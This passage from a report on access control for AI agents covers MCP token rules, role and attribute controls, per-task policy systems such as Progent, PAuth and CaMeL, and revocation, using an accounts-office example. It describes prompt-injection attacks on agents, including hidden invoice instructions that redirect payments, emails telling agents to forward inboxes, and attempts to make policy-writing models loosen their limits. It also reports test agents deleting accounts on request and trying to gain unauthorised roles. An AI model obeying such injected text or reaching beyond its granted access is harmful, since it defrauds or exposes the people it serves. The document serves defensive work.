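The Model Context Protocol (MCP) sets out its rules for access tokens in *Authorization* (2026). MCP's July 2026 version tightened these rules, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Supporting authorisation is optional, but servers reached over the web should follow the rules if they support it. Servers that run as local programs should instead take their credentials from their environment, for example from settings stored on the user's computer.

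The strictest rules concern which server a token is for. These rules matter because the systems that an agent connects may belong to several organisations (Tabata, 2026, *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*). A client must name the server it wants to use when it requests a token, and must include the token in every web request. The server must check that the authorisation server issued the token for that server, and must not accept or pass on any other token.

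Suppose the accounts office's agent uses a supplier's tool server to track deliveries. A dishonest supplier could try the agent's token on the office's invoice server. An invoice server that follows the rules would reject the token, because the authorisation server issued it for the supplier's server. According to the security rules from Model Context Protocol (2026), tying tokens to servers depends on the authorisation server supporting it.

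The rules about how much a token should allow are looser. A server should tell the client which scopes it needs, and the client should request only those. If the server doesn't specify any, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. That list is supposed to contain only the scopes needed for basic use, but a careless developer could publish all of them.

The specification also describes how an agent can get more access while it works. For example, if an agent with a token for reading invoices calls `create_payment`, the server refuses and names the missing scope. The client then requests a new token with its old scopes plus the new one and retries the call. Surapani and colleagues see value in this because the agent can start with little access and get more only when an operation requires it. But the procedure has no step for giving up the extra scope afterwards, and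 a hidden instruction can trigger it as easily as a real task can. The authorisation server therefore has to refuse any scope that the agent's roles do not justify. If it only asks the user for approval, the protection depends on how carefully the user reads the request.

MCP leaves the workings of the authorisation server to implementers. It does not define job roles or specify which scope each tool needs. The accounts office would have to decide, for example, that the Payment Preparer role corresponds to scopes for reading invoices, reading supplier records and creating payments. Surapani and colleagues add that MCP's authorisation rules cover only the connection between client and server. The rules don't narrow authority as one agent passes work to another or preserve a record of the person and task behind a request.

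A server can also misuse access it obtained properly. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns of a confused deputy attack on proxy servers, which connect agents to outside services. An outside service may keep a record that a user once approved the proxy. A malicious client can exploit that record to obtain access through the proxy without the user's consent.

### Roles in Amazon Bedrock Agents

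Some cloud platforms have built-in role checks. Surapani and colleagues examined the official documentation for one of them, Amazon Bedrock Agents. Each agent runs under a service role, a set of permissions in Amazon's Identity and Access Management (IAM) system. These permissions cover the models the agent can use, the document collections it can search and the files that describe its tools.

The tools run as small programs called Lambda functions. Each function has its own policy, which specifies the service role that may call it and can restrict access further to a particular agent. The accounts office could therefore put `read_invoice` and `create_payment` in separate functions and let only its payment agent's role call `create_payment`. If another agent's model produced a call to `create_payment`, Amazon's software would refuse it. If the office put both tools in one function, the function's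 policy could not allow one tool and block the other.

Every call goes through an IAM check, so the limit does not depend on the model following instructions. The service role identifies the agent but not the person who asked for the work, so the confused deputy problem remains unless the office adds another check. When one agent calls another, the second also works under its own role's permissions instead of a narrower set taken from the user's request. Surapani and colleagues found the same general pattern on Google's and Microsoft's platforms. They had no incident data, so their comparison does not show how well customers configure these controls.

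### The Skilder experiment

A service role gives an agent the same permissions throughout its work. In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), Stettler, Girardet and colleagues tested Skilder, a system in which agents activate roles as they need them. The researchers work for the company that makes Skilder.

An agent using Skilder starts with four general tools. One lists the roles available in that session, and another collects feedback. A third, `learn`, activates a role and returns its instructions and tools. The agent then uses the fourth, `call_tool`, to ask Skilder to run one of those tools. A program called the router rejects the call if the tool does not belong to a role the agent has learned.

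In RBAC terms, the catalogue contains the agent's authorised roles, and learning a role activates it. Because the model controls when a role is activated, an attacker could manipulate it into activating any role in the catalogue. Roles also stay active once learned, so the agent's permissions can only grow during a session. The main protection is that the operator fixes the catalogue before the session starts.

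The researchers tested six models and ran most scenarios ten times per model. In the social-engineering scenario, a person gets ordinary help from a support agent, then claims that a manager has verbally approved deleting some user accounts and insists that it is urgent. A run counted as safe if no accounts were deleted and the agent refused the request or referred it to someone else.

| Set-up | Safe runs | Could the agents reach the deletion tools? |
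|---|---|---|
| One agent with all tools exposed | 58.3% | Yes |
| A coordinator with four specialist agents | 95.0% | Yes |
| A coordinator without the administration specialist | 100% | No |
| Skilder with only the support role available | 100% | No |

With all tools exposed, agents deleted accounts in 23 of 60 runs. Results varied widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen 3.5 122B were safe in all runs, GPT-5.5 in four of ten, and Ministral 3 14B in none. With the full set of specialists, the coordinator passed the request to the administration specialist in half the runs. That specialist usually refused, but deletions still took place in three runs.

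Both set-ups that scored 100% had removed access to the deletion tools before the conversation began. The result supports enforcing a limit on roles but does not show that Skilder is better than restricting the list of specialists. Stettler and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that their system makes such limits easier to manage in one place, though they had no measurements of how much administration it saves.

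The experiment also used a simulated authorisation layer and invented data, so it tested the design and could not reveal faults in the product itself. A rerun of this scenario limited Skilder to the support role and no longer counted a blocked attempt as a failure. This scoring is reasonable for a permission check, but the 100% figure applies only when someone has chosen the right catalogue for the session.

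In another scenario, a security manager asked an agent to investigate a customer for fraud, contact the customer and export all the customer's personal data. The request sounded legitimate, but the company's rules forbade the last two steps. Agents with every tool handled the request correctly in 20% of runs, compared with 93.3% for Skilder and 98.3% for a coordinator with a restricted set of specialists. In some Skilder runs, Qwen tried to learn the billing role, which included the email and export tools. The system blocked this because the role was not in the session's catalogue.

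Some models had trouble with the extra steps. Across four ordinary support tasks, agents succeeded in 229 of 240 runs with all tools exposed and 198 of 240 with Skilder. Haiku, GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4 31B succeeded every time with Skilder. On a task involving a vague billing complaint, Ministral succeeded in nine of ten runs with the tools exposed and none with Skilder. Over the ten scenarios that all models ran ten times, Qwen passed 53 of 100 runs with Skilder and Ministral passed 61. Both often failed to find and learn the right role, so the router never received the necessary call. Stettler and colleagues advise against using either model where an agent has to discover roles without help.

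In three refund runs, Opus mistook the role's legitimate instructions for prompt injection and described the role-learning process to the customer. The mistake is understandable, because Skilder delivers those instructions as tool output, and an attacker's text can arrive the same way.

Role discovery also takes time. A simple customer lookup took about 9 to 12 seconds with Skilder and 3 to 6 seconds with all tools exposed. When there are many tools, role discovery can reduce token use because the model reads only the descriptions it needs. With 225 tools, the lookup used 9,084 tokens with Skilder and 51,330 without it. Token use was about equal with 30 tools, and Skilder used more with 15. These figures come from single runs with one model.

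The accounts office could avoid most of these difficulties for an agent with a fixed job. Its software could activate the Invoice Matcher role before the model starts and give the model no way to change it. The agent would then have only five tools to choose from and no role to discover, and the gateway would still refuse every other call.

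## Adding limits that roles cannot express

Suppose the accounts office gives an agent the Payment Preparer role and enforces it at a gateway. The role's `create_payment` tool initially pays only into a supplier's usual account, but the office changes it to accept an account number after some suppliers open a separate account for each contract. A criminal then sends a $4,800 invoice in the name of a real supplier, Northgate Paper, with a hidden instruction to use a new account. The agent calls `create_payment` with the criminal's account number. The gateway allows the call because the role includes that tool, and the payment joins Maria's approval queue.

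The role is correct, because preparing payments is the agent's job. But it only determines which tools the agent may call, and the fraud is in the arguments passed to those tools. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of common software frameworks for building agents, found the same gap in their default settings, which let developers choose an agent's tools but did not authorise each call.

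The office could attach three conditions to the role. A payment may not exceed $5,000, the supplier must be on an approved list, and the account must have been in the supplier's record for at least 30 days.

| Attempted payment | Amount limit | Approved supplier | Age of bank details |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,800 to a new account in Northgate's name | Allows | Allows | Refuses |
| $48,000 to the same account | Refuses | Allows | Refuses |
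| $4,800 to a company the criminal invented | Allows | Refuses | Refuses |
| $4,800 to Northgate's real account for goods worth $480 | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| $4,800 to an account that a criminal added to Northgate's record 40 days ago | Allows | Allows | Allows |

Only the condition on the age of the bank details stops the original fraud, and the last two payments pass all three conditions. Comparing each payment with the order would catch the inflated amount. A monthly limit on the total paid to each supplier would also help, because a dishonest supplier could otherwise send ten invoices for $4,800 each. But somebody has to think of each condition in advance.

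The enforcement point must itself also look up the age of the account in the supplier's record, because a hidden instruction could make the agent supply a false age.

### Role explosion and attributes

Ferraiolo and Kuhn's 1992 rules allowed such conditions but provided no way to write them. An office that used only roles would need a separate role for each combination of limits. Four payment-size bands, six countries and three supplier classes would require 4 × 6 × 3 = 72 roles. An agent that handles two bands in three countries for one supplier class would hold six. A fifth band would add 18 roles, and separating office hours from nights would double the total. The usual name for this growth is role explosion.

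Attribute-based access control (ABAC) avoids it by deciding each request from attributes of the subject, the object, the action and the environment, as Surapani and colleagues define it. NIST published a guide to the model, Special Publication 800-162, in 2014. With attributes, the office can keep one Payment Preparer role and add three conditions. For an agent *u* and a proposed payment *x*:

allow(*u*, *x*) only if `create_payment` ∈ perms(*u*), amount(*x*) ≤ limit(*u*), country(*x*) ∈ countries(*u*) and class(*x*) ∈ classes(*u*)

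The office records a payment limit, a list of countries and a list of supplier classes for each agent. It can then add a fifth payment limit without creating any roles. It can also use facts that change daily, such as the age of a bank account, which would be impractical to express as roles.

Somebody still has to keep the attributes correct. If a clerk puts a supplier in the wrong class, some agents can then pay it even though nobody has changed their permissions. Reviewing access also takes more work. To find out which agents can prepare a $3,000 payment to a new French supplier, an administrator has to evaluate the rule for every agent instead of reading a list of role members.

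"Adding Attributes to Role-Based Access Control" (Kuhn, Coyne and Weil, 2010) describes three ways to combine roles with attributes. With dynamic roles, attributes determine which role a user has at a given moment, so an agent might be a Payment Preparer only during office hours. In an attribute-centric system, the role is one more attribute, and a rule can grant access without mentioning it. In a role-centric system, the role sets the maximum permissions, and attributes can only reduce them.

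The role-centric approach seems the safest for agents. A mistake in a condition may let through a payment that the office meant to block, but it cannot let an Invoice Reader make payments. A reviewer can still find the worst case by reading the role's list of permissions.

### Permissions for a single task

General conditions still allow much more than a particular request needs. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues point out in *Beyond OAuth* (2026) that a $500 spending limit does not entitle an agent to pay $499 when its user asked it to pay $100. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to say that the work is done in a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box, and nobody could have written a policy that specific before the user made the request.

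In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model turns the user's request into a policy, which is a set of rules about tools and their arguments. If Daniel asks an agent to prepare a $480 payment to Northgate, the policy might allow `create_payment` only when the supplier is Northgate and the amount is at most $480. Ordinary software then checks each tool call against the rules and refuses any call that no rule allows.

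An agent sometimes discovers what a task requires only while working on it. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list calls for summarizing recent emails and posting the summary on the chat service Slack, so the model proposes a new policy that lets the agent read emails and post on Slack. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. The policy has no rule allowing `send_email`, so Progent blocks the call, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

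Progent treats changes that add permissions differently from changes that only remove them. If A(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

A(*P*′) ⊆ A(*P*)

An update passes without approval only if the new policy allows no call that the old one refused. A solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can all be true together, checks this by searching for such a call. Lowering Daniel's limit from $480 to $300 passes. Raising it to $4,800 needs approval, from a person or from rules that the operator has set. In tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of updates needed approval.

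In the same tests, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. On another collection, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures there involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task needed. Rules about arguments seem to have mattered, because a simpler defence, in which a model chose the agent's tools at the start and ignored their arguments, let more attacks through and made more ordinary tasks fail. When Luo and colleagues compared Progent with PRISM, they got weaker results from rules they had written by hand.

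Progent cannot stop an attack that uses only what the task requires. Shi and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo attacks of this kind, which try to persuade the agent to book a different but genuine hotel. They argued that an attacker who controls the hotel information could mislead a person just as easily. That is a fair reason to exclude the attacks from a test of permissions, but the 1.0% figure therefore does not cover frauds like an inflated invoice from a real supplier.

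### Exact calls and broad scopes

Sharma and colleagues' system, PAuth, tries to authorise the exact calls that a request implies. They object to OAuth scopes because a scope can allow transfers but cannot limit the agent to sending Bob $100. Finer scopes would not solve this, since nobody can list every amount and recipient in advance. Some amounts are also unknown until the agent starts work, as when a user asks it to pay off a quarter of a Citi balance from a Chase account.

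In PAuth, each service receives the user's request and uses a language model to work out which call it should expect. For the quarter-balance request, Chase expects:

transfer(from: the user, to: Citi, amount: Citi balance ÷ 4)

Citi returns the balance in a signed envelope, which binds the value to the call that produced it, so the agent cannot give Chase a figure of its own. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi. It refuses a payment of $101 to Citi, or $100 to anyone else, unless the user explicitly approves it. The agent's permissions end when the task is finished.

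Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 ordinary tasks and 634 bad calls, which changed arguments, substituted tools or skipped a condition in the request. PAuth accepted every task and blocked every bad call. They built the test collection themselves, partly from AgentDojo, and assumed that requests were unambiguous. PAuth also relies on the services to interpret requests correctly and report accurate data. If a clerk in the accounts office enters a false invoice, the invoice system will sign the false amount and the payment system will accept it.

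Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, accept less exact limits in return for using permissions that services already offer. They reconstruct a hierarchy from each service's published OAuth scopes, an idea they took from role hierarchies. The agent submits a plan, and a solver chooses the scopes that cover it at the lowest cost:

minimise Σ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ, so that at least one chosen scope allows each planned call

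Here *x*ᵥ is 1 if the solver chooses scope *v* and 0 otherwise, and cost(*v*) is the number of operations that the scope allows. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can give a higher total cost. Suppose a plan has two calls, and the narrowest scope for each allows five operations. Those two scopes cost 10 together, while a single scope that covers both calls and allows seven operations costs 7. In Google Calendar, 24 of 37 operations are available through more than one branch of the hierarchy. Xu notes that the study does not discuss whether the best answer is unique, and a different measure of cost could favour a different scope.

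The user approves any new scopes either once, for the session, or permanently, and MiniScope then checks each call against the approved scopes. Zhu and colleagues did not measure how many attacks this stops. In simulations of three months of Gmail use, between 18% and 60% of requests required a confirmation, depending on how cautious the user was. The solver and the checks added 1% to 6% to the running time.

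The solver also found excess permissions in real products. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested access to 50 operations when 32 were enough for its tools. The extra operations included changing and deleting emails, although the interface described the connector as read-only.

If a user had granted an agent only read access and refused to extend it, MiniScope would stop the agent from deleting messages even if an email tricked it into trying. Once the user had allowed sending, however, MiniScope would not stop the agent from sending a message to the wrong person. Zhu and colleagues chose to leave this gap to limit the number of approval requests.

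### When a model writes the policy

Hidden instructions can also mislead a model that writes permissions. Progent's model writes the first policy from the user's request alone, but then uses tool results to update it, and an attacker may have written those results. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (March 2026) warned that such results might lead Progent to loosen its own restrictions.

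The version of Progent described here, from May 2026, has two safeguards. Without seeing a call's result, a model first decides whether the call could justify a policy update. If an update would widen the policy, somebody has to approve it. The second safeguard depends on how careful the approver is. In the main tests, software simulated a careless user by approving every wider policy, so the solver blocked nothing and the low rate of successful attacks depended on the model writing good rules. The model mostly did, and attacks aimed at the policy updates raised the success rate only slightly. With updates switched off, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. No attacks succeeded when a security-conscious person reviewed the first policy and every wider one, but few offices could expect that much attention for every task.

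Attackers could also exploit the automatic approval of narrower policies. Suppose the current policy lets an agent pay any approved supplier. An attacker could try to persuade the model to narrow the policy to the one supplier the attacker wants the office to pay. The new policy allows fewer calls than the old one, so it would pass the solver's check.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a safer order of steps for programming agents. A model predicts what the task will require before any repository text or tool output is available. Software then turns the prediction into an upper limit for the whole task, including any sub-agents. The disadvantage is that the prediction cannot reflect anything the agent discovers later.

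Even the user's request may contain an attacker's words. Progent assumes the request is safe, and PAuth assumes users read each one carefully before submitting it. Zhu and colleagues are more cautious, because people paste emails and web pages into their requests. If Daniel pasted in Northgate's whole email and asked the agent to deal with it, a model writing the policy would treat the criminal's instruction as part of the request.

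In another approach, developers still write the rules, but the rules depend on facts about the task. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) gives each tool a risk level and a list of facts that must be true before the agent can see it. For example, a tool for transferring funds stays hidden until a trusted step has recorded that the user confirmed the payment. The system also shows a tool only when the agent needs it for the next step towards its goal.

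They compared this with a simpler version that considered only whether the agent needed a tool. With the simpler version, 25% of attacks on each of seven models led to a high-risk call. With the added risk checks, none did, and the agents still completed every task that needed an authorised action. The results were identical across models because 20 of the test's 80 tasks offered a dangerous shortcut, and the simpler version made it available. When attackers could forge the required facts, the rate returned to 25%.

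Much therefore depends on which steps the developers trust to record those facts. In the test, reading an email was enough to record approval to delete it, a lower standard than most offices would want. The system also does not check arguments, so an agent could still send the money to the wrong account after a genuine confirmation.

Limits can also be too strict. In *AgenTRIM*, Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026) count both unnecessary permissions and an agent's failure to use a tool it needs as faults. Iyer and Suresh Babu saw such failures when they gave risk too little weight in choosing the agent's route. The system planned a route that relied on a dangerous shortcut and then withheld that shortcut, so half of the tasks that needed an authorised action failed.

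### Restricting where data goes

The limits described so far mostly apply to one call at a time. Suppose Omar has an agent that may read the ledger and send email. He asks it to summarise last month's payments for him and to tell Northgate that its invoice has arrived. If the agent copies ledger entries into the email to Northgate, it leaks the company's accounts through two permitted calls. A list of approved recipients would not prevent this, because Northgate is supposed to receive an email. The office needs a rule that limits where the text of the email can come from.

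CaMeL, a 2025 design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, enforces rules of this kind. Before the agent reads any outside material, a model turns the user's request into a short program that sets out which calls the agent will make and which results will go into which arguments. Text that the agent retrieves later can supply a value, such as a date, but cannot add a step. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that security software can analyse the program to check whether the agent's plan matches the user's goal.

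While the program runs, the system keeps track of where each value came from and who may receive it. If a new value *z* combines *x* and *y*, only people who may see both can receive it:

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

Suppose only Maria and Omar may see the ledger, while Maria, Omar, Daniel and Northgate may see Northgate's invoice. Only Maria and Omar may then see text that draws on both, so the system would refuse to email it to Northgate, but it would allow an email based only on the invoice. A permission check would treat the two emails alike because the tool and the recipient are the same.

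Similar tracking can protect payments. The office could require the account number in `create_payment` to come from the supplier's record, never from an invoice. That would stop the fraud described at the start of this section, however convincing the invoice was.

As with the plan-first agents described earlier, a fixed plan does not make the data in it true. Someone also has to decide who may receive each kind of data. Shi and colleagues add that CaMeL requires changing the agent's internal design and affects how useful the agent is. Progent needs only a check between the agent and its tools.

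### Fixed limits or changing ones

Researchers disagree about how much an agent's permissions should change while it works. Del Rosario and colleagues favour a role as the outer limit, with narrower permissions for each step. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* similarly combines role-based ceilings with a list of forbidden combinations and a program that classifies the task. The main advantage is that people can review the outer limit before the agent encounters any hostile text.

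*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) argues that a fixed set of permissions fits a general-purpose agent badly. Its example is a programming assistant connected to GitHub, a service for storing code. With one common type of access token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can access. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes only two tools, both read-only. A narrower token would suit that task, but the next task may be to fix a bug, and the one after that may involve another repository. Asking the user for permission each time offers limited protection. The paper cites one company's report that users of its programming agent approved 93% of permission requests.

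Their proposal, elastic least privilege, gives the agent a small set of permanent permissions and lets it borrow more for a limited time. The owner sets an outer envelope in advance. The organisation also sets a ceiling of forbidden combinations, such as reading untrusted text, reading private data and publishing in the same session. Borrowed permissions use up a budget that refills slowly, and the agent can see what each would cost. Leaving out a surcharge for repeated requests, the cost per minute is:

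cost = *s* × Σ *w*, where *s* = 1 / (1 − φ)

The weight *w* of each borrowed permission is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The fraction φ measures how much of a forbidden combination the session already contains. For a forbidden combination of three elements, *s* is 1.5 when one is present and 3 when two are present. The system refuses the third element regardless of the budget.

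Suppose the assistant has read public issues, which count as untrusted text, and now has to fix a public repository. Borrowing permission to read the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units per minute. Borrowing write permission as well adds a second element of the forbidden combination, so the two together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units per minute. In a simulated repair, an agent that borrowed write access only when it was ready to make the change, and returned it afterwards, used 93 units. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes from the start would have used 240.

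In another simulation, a hidden instruction told the agent to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent borrowed read access to eight private repositories before its budget ran out. The system refused both attempts to publish because the session had already combined untrusted text with private data. Returning the read permissions did not clear that history, since the agent might still have had the code in its input. This rough form of data-flow control can also block legitimate work, such as moving private code to a public repository.

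The budget limited how much private code the agent could read, but the fixed ceiling prevented the leak. Both approaches keep an outer limit that the agent cannot change. They differ over whether a role and a plan should set the permissions inside that limit, or whether the agent should choose them as it works and see how much of the budget each one uses.

There is little evidence that showing costs to an agent would help. Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers in their simulations to illustrate the idea and have not tested it with a working agent. An earlier experiment by Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues found that privilege labels mostly delayed the use of broad tools, though labels combined with an instruction had a larger effect. Those labels carried no penalty, whereas an agent with a budget could run out of permissions before finishing its task. Parkinson and colleagues propose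 testing visible costs with and without an enforced budget, to separate the effect of seeing costs from the effect of the limit. The accounts office would gain little from using such a system for its Invoice Matcher, which does the same work every day. The system would be more useful for a programming assistant, because its owner cannot predict which repository it will need next.

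## Reviewing permissions, withdrawing them and learning from incidents

An agent's permissions can become too broad without anyone making an obvious mistake. Suppose Daniel goes on leave in March, and an administrator gives the Correspondent role to the agent that matches invoices so that it can answer suppliers' questions. Daniel comes back in April, but nobody removes the role. The accounts office has to review its agents' permissions regularly to catch leftover roles like this. It also needs a quick way to withdraw a permission, and a record of what the agent did while holding it.

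### A periodic review

The reviewer starts by listing each agent's roles. The 2004 standard requires every conforming product to provide a function for this, `AssignedRoles`. If the office uses a role hierarchy, the reviewer should call `AuthorizedRoles` instead, because `AssignedRoles` omits inherited roles. For an agent assigned only Payment Preparer, `AssignedRoles` returns that one role, while `AuthorizedRoles` also returns Invoice Reader.

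Both functions take the name of an account, so they cannot find an agent that the office doesn't know about or one that runs under a clerk's account. Such agents seem to be common. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 54% of organisations reported having between one and 100 unsanctioned agents. MeriTalk, a publication about US government technology, says that few federal agencies can produce an inventory of what their agents can reach. So the reviewer also has to look for agents elsewhere, such as in the authorisation server's list of programs that have received tokens.

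The next step is to list the permissions of each role. The standard's function for this, `RolePermissions`, is optional, as are two other useful functions. `UserPermissions` combines the permissions from all of an account's roles, and `UserOperationsOnObject` lists what an account can do to one object, such as the supplier file. If a product has none of these, the office has to assemble the list from the settings of its gateway and tool servers. The office should also list any limits outside the roles, such as the $5,000 cap on payments.

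The reviewer then compares the permissions the agent has with the ones it has used. These are invented figures for the matching agent over 90 days, in which it handled 5,400 invoices:

| Permission | Role it comes from | Calls in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| `read_invoice` | Invoice Matcher | 5,400 |
| `read_supplier` | Invoice Matcher | 5,400 |
| `check_paid` | Invoice Matcher | 5,400 |
| `create_payment` | Invoice Matcher | 5,220 |
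| `flag_invoice` | Invoice Matcher | 0 |
| `send_email` | Correspondent | 180 |

If granted(*a*) is the set of permissions that agent *a* has and used(*a*) is the set it has called, the unused permissions are:

granted(*a*) \ used(*a*) = {`flag_invoice`}

The symbol \ means "leaving out". Going by this result alone, the office would remove `flag_invoice` and keep `send_email`, when it should do the opposite. The agent has been emailing the clerks about its 180 doubtful invoices instead of putting them in the clerks' queue, so it is using a tool that can reach anyone for a job that a much safer tool could do.

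The reviewer should therefore test removals before changing anything, using sandbox runs like those in Luo and colleagues' PRISM study. The office runs the agent on copies of old invoices without `send_email`. If the agent still flags the doubtful ones, the office can remove the Correspondent role. The test invoices need to include rare cases, such as credit notes.

Finally, the reviewer records an owner for each agent. The owner can explain why the agent has each role and must agree to any change. Many agents have no defined owner. Only 15% of respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance's survey said that more than three quarters of their agents had one.

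Organisations also disagree about who the owner should be. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio, interviewed in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), would choose the business leader who approved the agent's use. The head of security would be responsible for what the agent can access and how quickly someone can stop it. Nandakumara warns that security staff otherwise end up owning business decisions by default. In the accounts office, the owner would be the manager who wanted invoices matched automatically, not the administrator who created the account.

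CISA, the US government's cyber security agency, recommends regular security assessments and continuous monitoring for agents. Scheduled reviews are a useful minimum, but some events justify an earlier review, such as a new model, a change to one of the agent's tools, or the departure of the agent's owner. For example, when a tool gains a function, every role that includes the tool gains more power, even though the role itself hasn't been changed.

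### Measuring what the limits cost

An office needs to measure the work that its limits prevent or slow down as well as the attacks they block, because a system that refused every call would get a perfect score if only blocked attacks counted.

Suppose the agent handles 1,800 invoices in a month, and the rule that bank details must be at least 30 days old stops 45 payments. A clerk investigates and finds that one was a fraud and 44 were for suppliers who had recently changed banks. If the other 1,755 payments were all genuine, the rate of wrongful refusals is:

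44 / (1,755 + 44) ≈ 2.4%

At six minutes each, the 44 wrongful refusals took up about four and a half hours of the clerk's time, which seems reasonable for stopping a $4,800 fraud. A 10-day rule might have stopped the same fraud with only 15 wrongful refusals, but one fraud is too little evidence that the shorter period is equally safe.

Wrongful refusals are easier to count than wrongly allowed calls, because genuine suppliers complain when their money does not arrive, while a successful fraud may go unnoticed for months. If the system blocks no attacks in a month, there may have been none, or the system may have missed them. The office can learn more by sending its own false invoices through a test copy of the system.

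Delay is simple to measure, but an average can hide the cases that matter. A check that takes 100 milliseconds adds 30 seconds to a task with 300 calls. That hardly matters for a task that runs overnight, but it would annoy a clerk waiting for an answer. The office should record the slowest tasks as well as the typical ones.

Third, approval requests take up people's attention. The office can measure the number of requests per task, the share that people approve and the time they take to decide. If Maria approves 99 of every 100 payments within three seconds, her approval is weak evidence that anyone has checked them. Measuring refusals without approvals can mislead, because an office can cut its wrongful refusals to zero by sending every doubtful call to Maria.

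These difficulties help explain why organisations put off setting limits. Nandakumara told Zorz that it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and that nobody wants to disrupt the work that made it useful. Organisations therefore plan to tighten the agent's access once they understand it better, but according to Nandakumara they rarely do.

### Withdrawing a role from a running agent

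Suppose the office discovers that someone has been manipulating the matching agent, and an administrator removes its Invoice Matcher role while the agent is in a session with that role active. The standard's description of `DeassignUser`, the command that removes a role from a user, lets implementers choose what happens next. The system can let the session finish normally, end it at once, or switch off the role and let the session continue. But the printed formula for the command specifies ending the session, so a developer who follows the formula may build a different system from one who follows the description.

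`CheckAccess` checks only the session's active roles. If the system lets the session continue unchanged, `CheckAccess` will keep allowing calls to `create_payment` after the administrator has removed the role.

Removing the permission from the role, by contrast, takes effect even in a running session. The command `RevokePermission` changes the list of role permissions, which `CheckAccess` reads every time, so the next call to `create_payment` fails. In an emergency, the administrator could remove `create_payment` from Invoice Matcher. This would also stop every other agent with that role from creating payments, which the office might want if those agents had all read the same malicious invoice.

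Access tokens can delay both kinds of withdrawal, because a tool server that relies only on a token accepts it until it expires. If *T* is the time left on the token in seconds and the agent makes a call every *d* seconds, it can make up to *T* / *d* further calls. For a one-hour token and a call every two seconds:

3,600 / 2 = 1,800 calls

That is the worst case, in which the administrator removes the role just after the agent receives its token. If the removal is equally likely at any point in the token's life, the average is 900 calls. The table compares other arrangements for the same agent.

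| How the system learns of the removal | Longest delay | Further calls, at most |
|---|---|---|
| It looks up roles at every call | None | 0 |
| It reuses each role lookup for 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 15 |
| It waits for a five-minute token to expire | 5 minutes | 150 |
| It waits for a one-hour token to expire | 1 hour | 1,800 |
| It waits for an eight-hour session to end | 8 hours | 14,400 |

A person with a leftover token might do a few things in an hour before noticing that something had changed. *A Stolen Token Is Useless. A Stale One Still Works* (Lane, 2026) discusses an essay by Michał Piszczek that compares this with what an agent could do. Piszczek estimates that a person takes two or three meaningful actions during a 30-second delay, while an agent can make hundreds of tool calls and start sub-agents. At 100 calls a second, an agent could make 90,000 calls before even a 15-minute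 token expires.

Piszczek's measure of the risk multiplies three quantities:

exposure = time until withdrawal is complete × rate of accepted actions × average irreversible impact

An office can therefore reduce its exposure without shortening the tokens. If the gateway allowed the agent only one payment a minute, a one-hour token would permit 60 further payments instead of 1,800. The exposure is also smaller for `create_payment` than for `send_email`, because someone can delete a prepared payment from Maria's queue before it goes out.

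### NIST's guidance on tokens

On 15 September, NIST (2026) announced final guidelines on protecting tokens. *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the guidelines recommend limiting access tokens to an hour and require systems to reject expired ones. Every token must also name the service it is for, and a service must reject a token that does not. The guidelines are voluntary. They apply to tokens that agents use, but NIST and CISA are still developing separate guidance on the wider risks of agent access.

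An hour is the maximum, and the example above suggests it is too long for an agent that can prepare payments. NIST's *Protecting Tokens and Assertions* (2025), the draft that preceded the final text, advised shorter lifetimes for tokens that give access to riskier resources and suggested single-use tokens for high-risk applications. The accounts office could let the agent read invoices with a one-hour token but require a new token for each payment.

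According to the draft, withdrawing access is hard when services decide from a signed token alone. These services do not contact a central server for each request, which makes them fast and lets them work across organisations, but it also means that nobody can always cancel every token immediately. The draft's main remedy is to combine short-lived access tokens with refresh tokens, which a program exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. The authorisation server can refuse that exchange once an administrator has removed the role. This limits the delay to the life of one access token, provided that the server checks the agent's current roles at each exchange. A server that renews the old scope without checking would let the agent continue indefinitely.

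Demonstrating Proof of Possession, which ties a token to a key, does not solve this problem, because the matching agent has the key and its requests remain valid after the office stops trusting it.

The draft points to ways for systems to share changes so that permissions can be withdrawn faster. An authorisation server could publish a list of cancelled tokens for services to check, or notify connected services when it detects signs that an attacker has taken over an account. These methods only help if the services act on the information.

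### Stopping work already under way

Cutting off new calls may leave earlier work running. Before 10:00, the matching agent might have passed part of a task to a sub-agent, exchanged its token for others, and scheduled a job for the evening. Piszczek describes a compromised session as the start of a branching set of credentials and jobs, and recommends deciding in advance which of them an instruction to stop the agent should cover. If the office cancels only the agent's own token, the sub-agent can continue with its own token.

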